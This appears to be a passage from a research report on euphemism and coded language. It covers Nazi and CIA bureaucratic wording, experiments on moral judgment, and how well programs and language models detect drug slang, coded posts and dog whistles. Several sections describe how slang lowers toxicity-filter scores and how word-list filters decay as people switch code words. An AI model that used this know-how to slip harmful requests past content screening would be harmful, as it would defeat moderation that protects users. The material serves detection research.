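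All four habits are normal in lawful offices. A tax authority processes 97,000 returns, and a ministry writes that an application "was refused" because it doesn't matter which clerk refused it. Administrators prefer general terms because one form has to cover thousands of different cases.

### The Wannsee protocol and the Korherr report

On 20 January 1942, Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the Nazi security police, met senior officials at a villa on the Wannsee in Berlin to coordinate what they called the final solution of the Jewish question. Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer in charge of deportations, wrote the minutes. COJS's *The German Final Solution 1941* gives an English translation. Eichmann wrote of the "evacuation" of Jews to the East and of labour columns in which many would fall away naturally, but he never wrote that anyone would kill them.

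At his trial in Jerusalem, Eichmann testified that the Wannsee Conference had mapped out the annihilation of 11 million Jews, as JTA reported in *Nazis Planned to Annihilate 11,000,000 Jews in Europe, Eichmann Reveals* (1961). He also said that the participants had talked bluntly about killing and that he had put this into official language for the minutes. He wanted the judges to see him as a clerk, so his account of who chose the words deserves some caution. But there is little reason to doubt that the participants discussed killing, because mass shootings were already under way and the first death camp had opened the month before the conference.

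The phrase "final solution" changed its meaning. In a 1957 statement quoted by Alpha History, Eichmann claimed he had suggested the term when it meant driving the Jews out of Germany. Later, he said, "these harmless words became a camouflage for the killing." He may have been boasting when he claimed to have invented the term, but the change he described fits Nazi policy, which moved from forced emigration to murder. A clerk who filed papers under that heading throughout would have seen no change in the wording.

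When the prosecutor asked Eichmann whether "Sonderbehandlung", or "special treatment", meant killing, he answered, "It also means killing, yes." According to the transcript in German History in Documents and Images, he added that it covered deportation, labour in the camps and the transfer of prisoners to arms factories. This broad meaning suited his defence that his department had no influence over what happened in the camps. It would also have suited the SS, since an official who arranged only the trains could take the term to mean only deportation.

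By 1943 the term "special treatment" had become a liability. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had asked his statistician, Korherr, for figures on the "final solution". Korherr (1943) supplied them in *Statistical Report on the “Final Solution,” known as the Korherr Report*. On 10 April Brandt (1943), of Himmler's personal staff, sent the report back with a correction. Himmler did not want the words "special treatment of Jews" used. Korherr was instead to write of the "transportation" of Jews to "the Russian East" and give the number who had "passed through" the camps in two regions of occupied Poland. Brandt added, "A different formulation must not appear." Korherr returned the changed report on 28 April, in a letter that the Beate Klarsfeld Foundation reproduces in *The Holocaust and the Neo-Nazi Mythomania* (1978).

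Brandt gave no reason. The most likely explanation is that too many people now knew what "special treatment" meant, and Himmler wanted a version of the report that he could show to Hitler and leave in the files. The correction was incomplete. The Beate Klarsfeld Foundation points out that "Sonderbehandlung" still appears on the next page, in a line that gives total evacuations as about 1.87 million.

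By then "special treatment" was a code word, and anyone who had learned it could search for it. Brandt replaced it with institutional code, using phrases that Jewish Virtual Library's *Compiling the Estimates on Numbers Exterminated* lists among the officially approved terms for camouflage. The phrases were partly accurate, since trains did transport the victims to camps. But the stated destination was false, and "passed through" suggests that people left the camps afterward. For the General Government, one of the two regions, Korherr reported about 1.27 million people. Historians later found the same number in a German telegram from January 1943, which divides it among Belzec, Sobibor, Treblinka and Majdanek. SS men murdered nearly everyone who arrived at the first three.

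### Interrogators, companies and a university

The same devices appear in the CIA's term "enhanced interrogation techniques", used under a government that had to answer to courts and a free press. *The enhanced interrogator* (Balfe, 2025) describes how psychologists designed, carried out and monitored the treatment of suspected terrorists in the programme, which ran from the early to the mid-2000s. The term covered a list of named procedures, including "walling", which meant slamming a detainee against a wall.

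In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its investigation, which compared this vocabulary with the CIA's own records. Interrogators had kept detainees awake for up to 180 hours, and an internal record described the waterboarding of one man as "a series of near drownings". So staff could write plainly when writing for each other. In August 2002, after people at a secret prison had raised legal doubts, the head of the agency's Counterterrorism Center told them to keep speculation about legality out of emails and cables, writing that "such language is not helpful". Like Brandt's letter, though in a very different programme, this instruction was about what the files would contain.

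Mariner writes that senior officials invented the "enhanced" vocabulary and the media soon adopted it. Wade describes an analysis by four Harvard students, who found that newspapers used the word "torture" for waterboarding much less often once the Bush administration disputed that it was torture. Readers got the milder word, though the editors may only have wanted to stay neutral in a political argument.

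Companies use similar euphemisms. *'Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool'* (Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi, 2021) lists "creative accounting" for dubious or illegal bookkeeping and "facilitating payments" for bribes. It also reports that Enron, the American energy company, described bribes in India as money to "educate Indians".

Euphemisms sometimes arise without anyone intending to invent them. Farrow and colleagues cite Lucas and Fyke's case study of the sexual abuse scandal at Pennsylvania State University. In 2001 an assistant football coach reported that he had seen Jerry Sandusky, a retired coach, abusing a boy in a shower. The university's president later testified that he had been told of "horsing around". People often soften bad news a little when they pass it to a superior, who is then free to believe the milder version. After a few such steps, the written record can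 sound harmless even though the first witness spoke plainly.

### What the wording does to readers

In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) tested whether a milder term changes how people judge the same act, in four studies with 1,906 US residents. Participants read short statements, such as that Emily works at a "meat processing plant" or at a "slaughterhouse", and rated how far they agreed with the action and how truthful the statement was. They judged actions more favourably when the statement used the milder term. They considered both versions largely truthful, and rated people who used milder terms as more moral and trustworthy than liars. A speaker can therefore use a milder term to gain much of the benefit of a lie with less risk to their reputation.

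Walker and colleagues found that the effect shrank but did not disappear when participants received more detail about the action. In an interview with Kara-Yakoubian (2021) for *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, Walker acknowledged that the setting was artificial. The people and events were fictional, and participants knew nothing about the speaker's biases or interests. Knowing about these might put a reader on guard in real life.

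*Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) reports similar results from studies of bribery and fraud with 3,081 participants in total. Euphemistic labels made the offences seem less serious, which weakened participants' wish to punish them. Openly recasting the labels in plain terms reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The size of euphemism's effect depends heavily on the example. Farrow and colleagues asked 680 people in France to each judge six unethical business practices, described either all in plain terms or all in euphemisms. The euphemisms softened judgments of five practices but made no significant difference for the sixth, the pollution of a river. For psychological harassment at work, euphemism reduced the share of participants willing to sign a petition against the practice from 81% to 28%. That result is extreme, since a simple comparison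 found a significant drop in willingness to sign for only three of the six practices.

*Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations* (Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of a typical shift. Thirty-eight people read 40 short scenes in three versions each. In one, a blood donor is asked about his HIV status and either lies about it, "conceals" it or talks about it. The average severity rating, from 0 to 5, was 4.09 with the plain word, 3.61 with the euphemism and 0.74 for the harmless version. The euphemism closed only about a seventh of the gap between a violation and harmless conduct, so most readers evidently still understood that somebody had done something wrong.

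The researchers also recorded electrical brain activity. Plain and euphemistic words did not reliably differ in an early response associated with retrieving a word's meaning, but plain words produced a stronger response about half a second after they appeared. Gorodnicheva and colleagues infer that euphemisms affect how readers evaluate an event more than whether they understand the word. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking were no less susceptible to euphemism, although a sample of 38 could easily miss such a difference.

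One explanation for all these results is that readers reason sensibly from different information. Farrow and colleagues concede that "facilitating payments" could suggest a fee for a legitimate service. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in their review *The Psychology of Framing*, likewise see framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different things. This would explain why the effect weakens in Walker's studies when readers are given more detail.

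Wording still matters when everyone has the facts, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment of *An Indecent Proposal* (Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), 118 participants read neutral accounts of unethical acts, such as glancing at someone else's test and changing some of their own answers. Only the question that followed varied, calling the act either "to check your answers" or "to cheat on the test". Participants found the act more permissible under the milder description. With other factors set aside, the wording accounted for about 19% of the variation in permissibility ratings, but under 4% of the variation in how likely participants thought the act was.

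Leaving out the agent can also change how readers assign blame. Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky in which people read about an accidental restaurant fire. Readers assigned more blame and more of the cost to the woman involved when the account said "she toppled the candle" than when it said "the candle toppled". The second wording is in the active voice, but like many passives it omits who acted.

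Published effects of this kind are probably somewhat inflated. Flusberg and colleagues cite an average effect of half a standard deviation on moral judgments when the same facts are framed positively or negatively, but this falls to 0.22 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Even a small effect could matter for an intent classifier because people often label its training data. If annotators judge a borderline request more leniently when it sounds official, the classifier will learn to do the same.

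### Does the language also persuade the people who use it?

The psychologist Albert Bandura thought that euphemism works on the person doing harm as well as on the audience. In his theory of moral disengagement, people usually refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, but they can do serious harm once they find a way to switch off this self-condemnation. He describes eight ways of doing so, including euphemistic labelling, finding a moral justification, shifting responsibility to a superior and regarding the victims as less than human. Ethics Unwrapped's *Working the System* quotes him as writing that euphemisms serve to "detach and depersonalize doers from harmful activities."

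Some experiments support Bandura. Chakroff and colleagues asked half their participants about their own conduct and half about a stranger's. Milder wording made people say they were more likely to do the act themselves, mainly to the extent that it made the act seem permissible. This link was much weaker when they predicted what a stranger would do. Bandura's theory implies this pattern, although the participants were only imagining what they would do.

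Experiments with money test how wording affects actual choices. *The power of moral words* (2019) describes a game in which one participant decides who gets a small sum. The researchers change the names of the options but keep the payoffs the same. *Playing with words* (2021) reviews results from such games. People were most likely to leave the money to the other person when their options used the word "steal" and least likely when they used "boost". Differences in moral judgment explained the effect.

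Other evidence is less favourable. *Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying* measured how much pupils endorsed different excuses for bullying in different situations. Moral justification rose by about 0.7 standard deviations when the victim was mean, while euphemistic labelling varied by only 0.1 to 0.2 between situations. Pupils may use mild words for bullying out of habit, but they do not seem to use them more when they need an excuse.

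In the historical cases, euphemism seems to have served more to conceal harmful acts than to help officials deceive themselves. By Eichmann's account, the men at Wannsee talked openly about killing and agreed to it anyway, and the mild wording came later, in the minutes. Euphemism may have mattered more to people further from the decision, such as railway staff, but the documents alone can't show whether it did.

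### Why a list of words is not enough

The private code of a 1950s price-fixing conspiracy makes a useful contrast with official language. Managers at General Electric, Westinghouse and other American makers of electrical equipment secretly fixed prices and shared out contracts. They called their meetings "choir practice" and the attendance list a "Christmas card list", gave each company a number, and took turns submitting the lowest bid under a scheme known as "phases of the moon". In 1961 a federal judge fined the companies and sent seven executives to jail.

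These were true code words. "Choir practice" was a false description of a meeting about the price of switchgear, and anyone who checked could have found that out. Once a member of the conspiracy had explained the terms, an investigator could put them in a glossary and search every file for them. False alarms would be rare, since sales managers at rival firms rarely have a real choir practice to discuss.

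A glossary of Brandt's letter would contain words like "transportation", "camp" and "passed through". Those words also appear in the files of railways, refugee agencies and school holiday organisers, so a program that flagged them would mostly flag lawful work. A more distinctive phrase such as "special treatment" is easier to search for, but the SS took only 18 days to replace it in Korherr's report. An official list of approved substitutes is not a reliable warning sign either. Farrow and colleagues cite a newspaper report that the US Department of Agriculture asked staff in 2017 to write "weather extremes" instead of "climate change".

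Institutional code also removes clues like the price of Pinillos's laptops, because a vague but true description is consistent with everything else in the file. A reader has to ask more specific questions, such as who the "units" are, whether they agreed to the procedure and what happens to them at the end. Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can ask such questions, but some documents will not contain the answers.

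In his report, Korherr counted the evacuated Jews as losses from the Jewish population of Europe. The "Russian East" is in Europe, so they would still have belonged in the total if they had only been moved there.

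## Can software find code words for drugs and other crimes?

Drug slang should be easier for software to find than the official language of Korherr's report. When a dealer writes "popcorn" to mean marijuana, the surrounding words have nothing to do with snacks, and a program that has processed enough posts can detect the mismatch.

Computational linguists have worked for about ten years on programs that find code words. The earlier programs search a large collection of posts and list likely code words, which a human moderator can check. More recent ones judge a single post, as an intent classifier must judge a single request.

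### Comparing how two groups use a word

Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Reading Thieves’ Cant*, built a program called Cantreader that compares the words that appear near a term on criminal forums with those that appear near it elsewhere. On Silk Road, an online drug market, "popcorn" appeared near "nugz" and "buds", while in ordinary writing it appears near "eat" and "chocolate".

To measure the difference, the program turns each word into a vector, a list of 200 numbers that it learns by predicting the word's neighbours. Words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors. The similarity score is close to 1 if two vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Comparing one word across two collections is difficult because training is partly random. When Yuan and colleagues trained a standard program twice on identical text, the two vectors for the same word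 had an average similarity of only 0.49. They therefore trained one network on both collections together, with a separate entry for each word in each collection. On two identical copies of a text, the average similarity was then 0.98, so a low score meant that people used the word differently in the two collections.

A word can be used differently on Silk Road than in ordinary writing without being criminal code. Yuan and colleagues chose Reddit as their ordinary collection because forum users write less formally than encyclopedia editors. But some words are used unusually on Reddit itself. "Damage", for instance, turned up there mostly in talk about computer games, while on Silk Road it kept its usual meaning. To filter out such words, the program also compares Reddit with Wikipedia. It reports a word as probable code only if its use differs between Silk Road and Reddit but is similar on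 Reddit and Wikipedia.

For "popcorn" the two similarities were 0.256 and 0.474. Yuan and colleagues count a similarity as low if it is more than 1.65 standard deviations below the average for words with a similar number of dictionary senses. About 5% of ordinary words would fall below this cut-off by chance. The highest cut-off they list for Silk Road is 0.214, so at those settings the program would have missed their own example. Presumably the example comes from a different run.

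Once the program has found a suspicious word, another classifier predicts what kind of thing the word refers to. It gave a 93% probability that "popcorn" meant marijuana. Often it can identify only a broad category, such as "illegal drug" for "horse", which means heroin.

Yuan and colleagues ran Cantreader on 375,993 discussion threads from four criminal forums and got 3,462 terms. It found 598 of 774 code words they already knew, a recall of 77%. They checked 200 of the other terms by hand and judged 182 genuine, a precision of 91%.

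Zhu and colleagues could not reproduce those figures, even after contacting the original researchers. When they ran Cantreader on their own collection of drug posts, none of its top 20 candidates and only 10 of its top 100 appeared on the DEA's published slang list. They also found the program very sensitive to its settings. The two tests differ, because a human checker would accept some genuine slang that is missing from an official list, but that can hardly explain a fall from 91% to 10%.

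Cantreader also can't handle phrases, and it skips any word that doesn't occur in at least 20 different contexts in both the criminal and the ordinary collection. It would therefore skip one-time codes like those of the Russian drug gangs.

### Filling in the blank

In 2021, Zhu and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting from the plain names of drugs and looking for other words that could take their place. They used BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, and trained it further on 1.27 million Reddit posts from forums about drugs and dark web markets.

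One post mentions a "22 year old former heroin addict" with whom the writer used to take drugs. The program deletes "heroin" and has BERT rank every word in its vocabulary by how well it fits the gap. The names of drugs rank near the top because "addict" and "drugs" are close by. The program keeps a sentence only if one of its known drug names is among BERT's top five words, so it keeps this one. It discards "Why is it so hard to find heroin?" because, without the drug name, the writer could as easily be looking for "jobs" or "gold", and the sentence gives no clue about which words mean drugs.

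The program then adds up each candidate word's probabilities over all the sentences it has kept:

score(c) = Σ P(c | m)

Here c is the candidate word and m is a sentence with a gap. If BERT gives "dope" a probability of 0.08 in the sentence about the addict and 0.05 in another about an overdose, its score so far is 0.13. Over thousands of sentences, these small probabilities add up to a higher score for a real drug word than for a word that suits only one sentence. The words with the highest scores are the candidates.

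Zhu and colleagues tested the method on three subjects and checked the candidates against the DEA list and slang dictionaries.

| Subject | Correct in top 10 | Correct in top 20 | Correct in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 50% | 45% | 36% |
| Weapons | 40% | 45% | 20% |
| Sex | 70% | 40% | 19% |

No earlier method got more than 30% of its top ten right on drugs. Much of the masked-word method's improvement came from discarding uninformative sentences, since its precision was also only 30% without that step. The real precision was probably somewhat higher than the table shows. Zhu and colleagues checked ten highly ranked drug candidates that had been counted as wrong based on the DEA list, and judged only five to be real mistakes. "Mushrooms", for example, was missing from the list.

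A moderator can know that a word is code without knowing what it means, so the researchers built a second program to identify the drug. It collects every sentence that contains the slang term and discards those that don't seem to be about drugs. For each remaining sentence, a classifier predicts which drug name belongs in place of the slang term, and each prediction counts as a vote. In their example, "weed" gets 36,100 votes for marijuana and 4,200 for ecstasy.

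With 33 drugs to choose from, the program's first answer was right for 20% of slang terms, and the right drug was among its first three answers for 38%. Guessing at random would be right about 3% of the time. Sentences about different drugs are often similar, because people discuss the price, quality and effects of all of them. The program did better on weapons, where it was right for 33% of terms with nine choices, and on sex, where it was right for 32% with twelve. This accuracy is useful to a moderator who wants a hint, but far too low for a program that acts on its own.

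Zhu and colleagues raise a doubt about their own test similar to Judge Wynn's in the Campbell case. The people who wrote these posts may not have been hiding anything. On a forum about drugs, "pot" is the normal word, and other users might suspect somebody who always wrote "marijuana" of being an undercover officer. The researchers expect their method to hold up moderately well against deliberate evasion, since a writer who disguises the context as well as the word may also confuse the intended reader, but they had no data to check this.

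### Judging a word in its sentence

Even with a good list of code words, a moderator can't tell from the list whether someone who writes "speed" means the drug. *Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (Song, Jang and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents JEDIS, a program that takes a sentence and one word in it and determines whether that word refers to a drug there.

Training a classifier for this would normally take thousands of hand-labelled sentences, which go out of date as slang changes. Song and colleagues generated the labels automatically. They took 46 drug names from the DEA's report that have no innocent meaning, such as "cocaine". Any sentence containing one of these names supplies a positive example. In "Cocaine was super clean on the nose and gave a great feeling", "cocaine" is the positive example and "nose" can serve as a negative one. Sentences without any of the 46 names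 supply more negative examples. Some of these labels are wrong, because "molly" is not one of the 46 names and the program may label it as harmless even when it means the drug.

A classifier trained directly on these examples would learn the 46 names and nothing else. This is an extreme form of the shortcut described at the start of the report, because the word and the label match perfectly. Song and colleagues prevent it by deleting the target word from each sentence before giving it to the classifier, a step they call delexicalization. The classifier has to use the remaining words, such as "was super clean on the nose", to predict whether the missing word was a drug, so what it learns can apply to drug names that weren't in its training examples.

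Deleting the word has a cost. A coffee lover might also call something "super clean" and say that it gave a great feeling, and with the word missing the classifier can't tell the difference. JEDIS therefore has a second part that does use the target word, in the form of a vector that reflects its meaning in that sentence. The final probability is a weighted average of the two:

p = α × p(context) + (1 − α) × p(word)

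The program learns the weight α during training.

The training text came from two collections. After cleaning, the Reddit posts gave 4.8 million sentences, of which about 281,000 contained one of the 46 names. Posts from the Silk Road forum gave 3.1 million sentences, about 160,000 of them with a name. On two test sets that people had labelled by hand, JEDIS detected on average 4.23 times as many different drug terms as the methods based on word lists. It also had a substantially higher F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall and is high only if both are:

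F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

General-purpose language models can now do a similar job without special training. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real tweets. They told each model to reason about a tweet and then state whether it referred to opioids.

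"Smack", which can mean heroin, shows how hard the task is for a list of code words. Of 5,895 tweets that contained the word, only 28 were about opioids, so a filter that flagged them all would have been wrong more than 99% of the time. GPT-5 flagged 30 tweets and found 25 of the 28. The human labeller had marked the other five it flagged as unclear. Gemini found 27 of the 28 but also raised 45 false alarms.

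Carpenter and colleagues also tested tweets that they had not selected by keyword. Of the 4,062 they labelled by hand, 114 concerned opioids. The models found between 69% and 97% of these, and six published word lists found between 5% and 39%. These figures probably overstate the models' recall. The researchers labelled every tweet that GPT-4 had flagged but only a small sample of the hundreds of thousands it had not, so they would not have counted most of the opioid tweets that GPT-4 missed. Some lists had better precision than any model, though, because they contained only unmistakable terms.

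The models sometimes detected slang that the human labeller had missed. All four classed a tweet mentioning "actavis" as opioid-related, but the labeller had marked it unrelated. The researchers then found that Actavis was a drug company that used to make a codeine cough syrup popular with recreational users, and concluded that the models were probably right.

The safety filter attached to GPT-4 did much worse than the model itself. It blocked 267 of the "smack" tweets, none of which the labeller had marked as being about opioids, and let the heroin tweets through. Carpenter and colleagues say that the filter generally reacted to graphic violence, sex or other objectionable content.

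### Terms that are new to the program

All these tests include slang that a program could have encountered before. The criminals who most want to avoid detection may invent new terms, which are much harder to catch. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a test for this in *Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection*. They chose 22 drug terms, fifteen single words and seven two-word phrases, and collected 20 sentences for each from Reddit forums about drugs, hacking and dark web markets. They removed all other sentences containing those terms from the collection and withheld the list of terms during training. The programs then had to find these 440 uses of unfamiliar drug slang among about 90 million words.

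Four of the six older methods, including Cantreader, found essentially no code words. The masked-word method of Zhu and colleagues did slightly better. Li and colleagues trained their program on sentences with half the words blanked out, which is a harder form of training. The program first discards most of the harmless text and then guesses missing words. The researchers report a 76-fold improvement in precision over the best earlier method.

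That improvement is large mainly because the earlier method did so badly. The paper reports precision per thousand flagged words, which rose from 0.06 to 4.61 when each program could flag any word that ranked among the top 20 guesses for its gap. So fewer than five of every thousand words the new program flagged were among the hidden terms. Its recall was 0.53, so it found roughly 230 of the 440 uses, and it must have flagged about 50,000 words to do so.

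That is a decent result for a target this rare. Only about one word in 205,000 was a hidden drug term, compared with one in 217 among the words the program flagged, an almost thousandfold improvement. But a moderator would still have to read more than 200 false alarms for each real find, mainly because the terms are so rare. The program wrongly flagged less than 0.1% of the harmless words, but there were so many harmless words that these false alarms far outnumbered the correct flags.

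The true precision may have been a little better, because the forums also contained plenty of well-known drug slang outside the 22 terms, and the scoring appears to treat those words as errors. But some of the extra finds that Li and colleagues list as confirmed are doubtful. One is "holy grail", which the post's author seems to use in its ordinary sense to describe the rarest drugs he can get. The test itself is also open to doubt because the hidden terms weren't new. They came from the DEA's list, so some could have appeared in BERT's original training data.

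Carpenter and colleagues avoided this last problem by making up slang. They took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 harmless tweets that used the same ambiguous words, and replaced each of those words with the name of a Pokémon, a video game creature. No drug user calls heroin by that name, so the models could use only the rest of the tweet. Their precision averaged 98.1%, but their recall averaged 58.7%, compared with near-perfect scores on most of the original tweets. The DEA list caught only the 10% of altered opioid tweets that contained another listed word.

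So large language models can often recognise a drug reference from context alone, which the older programs could hardly do. Their precision would be lower in ordinary use, though, because half the tweets in this test were about opioids. A precision of 98.1% here means wrongly flagging about one harmless tweet in 80. If opioid tweets were as rare as they were among the "smack" tweets, the same error rates would mean that only about one in five flagged tweets was about opioids. This is a rough estimate, since it depends on about one mistake per model. The recall figure, by contrast, might be too low, because a model that recognises a Pokémon has some reason to think the tweet is about a game, and real new slang would not give it that reason.

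### Eleven ways to hide a meaning

Drug slang is only one kind of coded language, and most of the programs so far look for a single odd word. Firoozfar and colleagues tested a wider range, using 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from Bluesky, another social network, written between October 2025 and May 2026. Two annotators marked each coded expression, and 44.8% of the posts contained at least one.

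The researchers sorted the expressions into eleven mechanisms and tested whether describing them to a language model helps it find coded posts. The last two columns give GPT-5.4's recall on posts that use each mechanism, without and then with the descriptions.

| Mechanism | How it hides the meaning | Recall without | Recall with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthographic transformation | Changes the spelling | 80% | 94% |
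| Phonetic substitution | Uses something that sounds similar | 65% | 76% |
| Formal compression | Uses initials or a shortened word | 59% | 72% |
| Formal encoding | Applies a cipher or similar rule | 59% | 95% |
| Sign reassignment | Gives an existing word or symbol a private meaning | 56% | 71% |
| Morpho-lexical encoding | Builds a new word from familiar parts | 52% | 82% |
| Referential alias | Gives a person or organisation another name | 62% | 100% |
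| Semantic circumlocution | Talks around the subject | 65% | 76% |
| Metaphor and metonymy | Names something similar or associated | 73% | 93% |
| Pictorial encoding | Uses emoji or other pictures | 83% | 93% |
| Cross-linguistic transformation | Switches to another language or script | 40% | 80% |

Some rows are based on very few posts, only 10 for switching languages and 29 for aliases. The rows that matter most for this report are sign reassignment, which covers code words, and circumlocution, which covers euphemism and deliberate vagueness. Even with the descriptions, GPT-5.4 missed 29% of posts with reassigned signs and 24% of posts with circumlocution. Changes of spelling were much easier to detect, perhaps because an odd spelling suggests that the writer is hiding something. The phrase "that kind of content" contains nothing odd, so a model has to work out from the context that the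 writer means pornography.

Over the whole collection, GPT-5.4 classified 78.5% of posts correctly without the descriptions and 84.3% with them. Labeling every post "not coded" would have been right for 55.2%. The gain came from catching more coded posts. Recall rose from 60% to 77%, while the false-positive rate rose from about 7% to 10%. The other two models gained less, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 going from 82.2% to 83.2% and DeepSeek V4 from 79.8% to 82.8%. Two older taxonomies with only partial sets of descriptions left all three models less accurate than no taxonomy.

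Firoozfar and colleagues also trained two conventional classifiers on the posts, grouping them by keyword so that no coded word appeared in both training and test. Accuracy was about 68%. This test is much fairer than most in the field because a classifier can't pass it by memorising words. The language models weren't restricted in this way, and their original training data may well have included many of the expressions, so part of their lead probably comes from a larger vocabulary rather than better reasoning about context.

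The results were weaker in Chinese. Firoozfar and colleagues used 800 Google Maps reviews of restaurants and other places from *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026). With the descriptions, Sonnet 4.6 classified 80.7% correctly, GPT-5.4 70.0% and DeepSeek V4 62.9%. Always answering "not coded" would have been correct 51% of the time. Without the descriptions, GPT-5.4's accuracy was only 58.3%. Finding the exact coded words was harder, and no model's F1 score on this task exceeded 0.53. Wan, Li and Huang had tested different models and found that none was best on every measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, while a small Qwen model had the highest precision.

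A program that passes all these tests still detects only that a writer is being indirect. Coded language is also used by disgruntled diners, and by vulnerable people who need to discuss a sensitive subject on a platform that hides posts about it. Firoozfar and colleagues therefore suggest their taxonomy as a first screening step and warn against using it to remove posts automatically.

### From English to Turkish and back

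A program that has learned what euphemism is, and not just which phrases are euphemisms, should be able to recognize euphemisms in another language. Biyik and colleagues tested this with XLM-R, a language model trained on text in 100 languages. They used about 70 expressions in English and 70 in Turkish, each with examples of euphemistic and literal use. About half the expressions in each language had a counterpart in the other, such as "pass away" and the Turkish "vefat etmek", while the rest, such as "the birds and the bees", had none.

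A model trained on English expressions with a Turkish counterpart had an F1 score of 0.85 on English expressions of that kind and 0.68 on the matching Turkish ones. A model trained on the Turkish expressions scored 0.80 in Turkish and 0.64 on the matching English ones. Having a counterpart helped less than the researchers had expected. Models trained on Turkish expressions without an English counterpart did slightly better on English than models trained on those with one.

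Some of the apparent successes come from the mix of examples. English-trained models scored 0.90 on Turkish employment euphemisms that have no English equivalent, but 82% of those examples were euphemistic. A program that labelled every example a euphemism would also score about 0.90, if F1 is calculated for the euphemistic class. Biyik and colleagues attribute the result to this imbalance. Turkish-trained models scored only 0.36 on English employment terms with no Turkish equivalent. They missed "between jobs", for which Turkish speakers normally use a direct term.

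Other mistakes suggest that the model memorised phrases. The Turkish phrase "dört kollu", literally "four-armed", is a euphemism for a coffin, but the model also labelled it a euphemism in a sentence about a depiction of a four-armed goddess. The experiment may have encouraged this because examples of the same expression could appear in both the training and test data. Firoozfar and colleagues rule out this overlap by grouping examples by keyword. GPT-4o, a larger model given instructions but no training examples, had an average F1 of 0.75, close to the 0.77 of models trained for the task and tested in the language they were trained on, but it labelled too many sentences as euphemistic, especially in Turkish.

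For a company that screens requests in dozens of languages, good results in English are weak evidence that screening will work in the others. Languages often share taboos, but each has its own ways to avoid naming them.

### Why word lists decay

Many platforms still use word lists because they are cheap, fast and easy to explain. But the lists get worse over time because the people they target can switch to new code words.

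Slang can help a post get past a filter even when the filter does more than check a list of words. Zhu and colleagues replaced plain drug, weapon and sexual terms in sentences with slang equivalents, then ran both versions through Perspective, a Google tool that scores how toxic a text is. The average score fell from 0.612 to 0.522 for sexual terms and from 0.209 to 0.178 for drugs, and barely changed for weapons. These differences are modest, but a few hundredths can bring a post that is just over the filter's threshold below it.

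Once moderators learn the new word and add it to the list, the group can choose another, just as Himmler's office replaced "special treatment". The group can adopt a word in a day, while the moderators have to notice it, work out what it means and check how many innocent people use it. Suppose a list covers 80% of the drug references on a forum, and each month 5% of the references it still covers move to words it doesn't contain. If the list stayed the same, it would cover about 43% after a year.

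New terms appear steadily, though the real rate is hard to measure. Yuan and colleagues counted about 25 a month on Hack Forums, one of their four sites. Of the 736 innocent-looking drug terms Cantreader flagged across all four sites, 692 were missing from the DEA's list. Some were probably the program's mistakes, and some were old words the DEA had overlooked.

Lists also accumulate words that criminals no longer use, and these can produce only false alarms. The DEA's list gives "car" as a term for cocaine, but Yuan and colleagues checked every thread containing the word and found no sign that anybody used it that way. On the tweets that Carpenter and colleagues had not selected by keyword, the DEA list had a precision of about 5%.

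People also replace words when they aren't trying to hide anything. Polite words for unpleasant things tend to take on the unpleasantness, so speakers look for new ones, a process Steven Pinker calls the euphemism treadmill. Slang also changes because young people don't want to sound like their parents. A list goes out of date in these cases too, though more slowly.

The need to be understood limits how often code words can be replaced. Two conspirators can change their code with every message, but a dealer who advertises to strangers has to use words they know, and loses customers by changing them too often. This may be why some terms last for years after outsiders have learned them. "Ccs", for stolen credit cards, was already in use on the forums in March 2008 and still in use in May 2016, when Yuan and colleagues' data ended.

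## Can language models recognise dog whistles and implicit hate?

Programs that find drug slang rely on a mismatch between a word and its surroundings, but a dog whistle usually doesn't create one. The speaker wants most of the audience to hear an ordinary remark, so the whole sentence also has to make sense with the innocent meaning. To notice the second meaning, a reader has to know something about the people who use the phrase.

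### Who hears the whistle

Saul calls a dog whistle overt if its intended audience recognises the hidden message, and covert if it influences people without their noticing. In one of her overt examples, George W. Bush often said he opposed *Dred Scott*, the 1857 ruling that no black person could be an American citizen. This puzzled most listeners, since nobody in modern politics defends the ruling. But abortion opponents often discuss it alongside *Roe v. Wade*, as another Supreme Court decision that deserved to be overturned, and they understood that Bush was on their side.

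Covert dog whistles work on people who would reject the message if they noticed it. In an experiment that Saul describes, Hurwitz and Peffley asked Americans whether they would rather spend money on prisons for "violent criminals" or on antipoverty programmes. For half the participants, they changed the phrase to "violent inner city criminals". Answers to the first version were unrelated to racial attitudes. With "inner city" added, people who held negative stereotypes of black Americans became more likely to choose prisons, and people who rejected the stereotypes became less likely to. The added words seem to have led participants to apply attitudes they already held, without telling them anything new about crime.

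Saul's best-known example of a covert dog whistle is a 1988 election advertisement about Willie Horton, a black prisoner who raped a woman and stabbed a man while on leave from prison. The advertisement showed his photograph but did not mention race. Seeing it made racially resentful voters more likely to favour George H. W. Bush. This effect began to weaken when Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist, which Saul uses to show that covert dog whistles fail once people notice them. *A Simple Theory of Overt and Covert Dogwhistles* (2023) accepts that overt and covert dog whistles differ but rejects Saul's explanation of the difference.

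People can also pass on a dog whistle without meaning to. Many of the journalists who replayed the Horton ad in stories about crime or negative campaigning presumably did not want to stir up racial feeling, but they gave the ad a far larger audience than the original broadcasts had.

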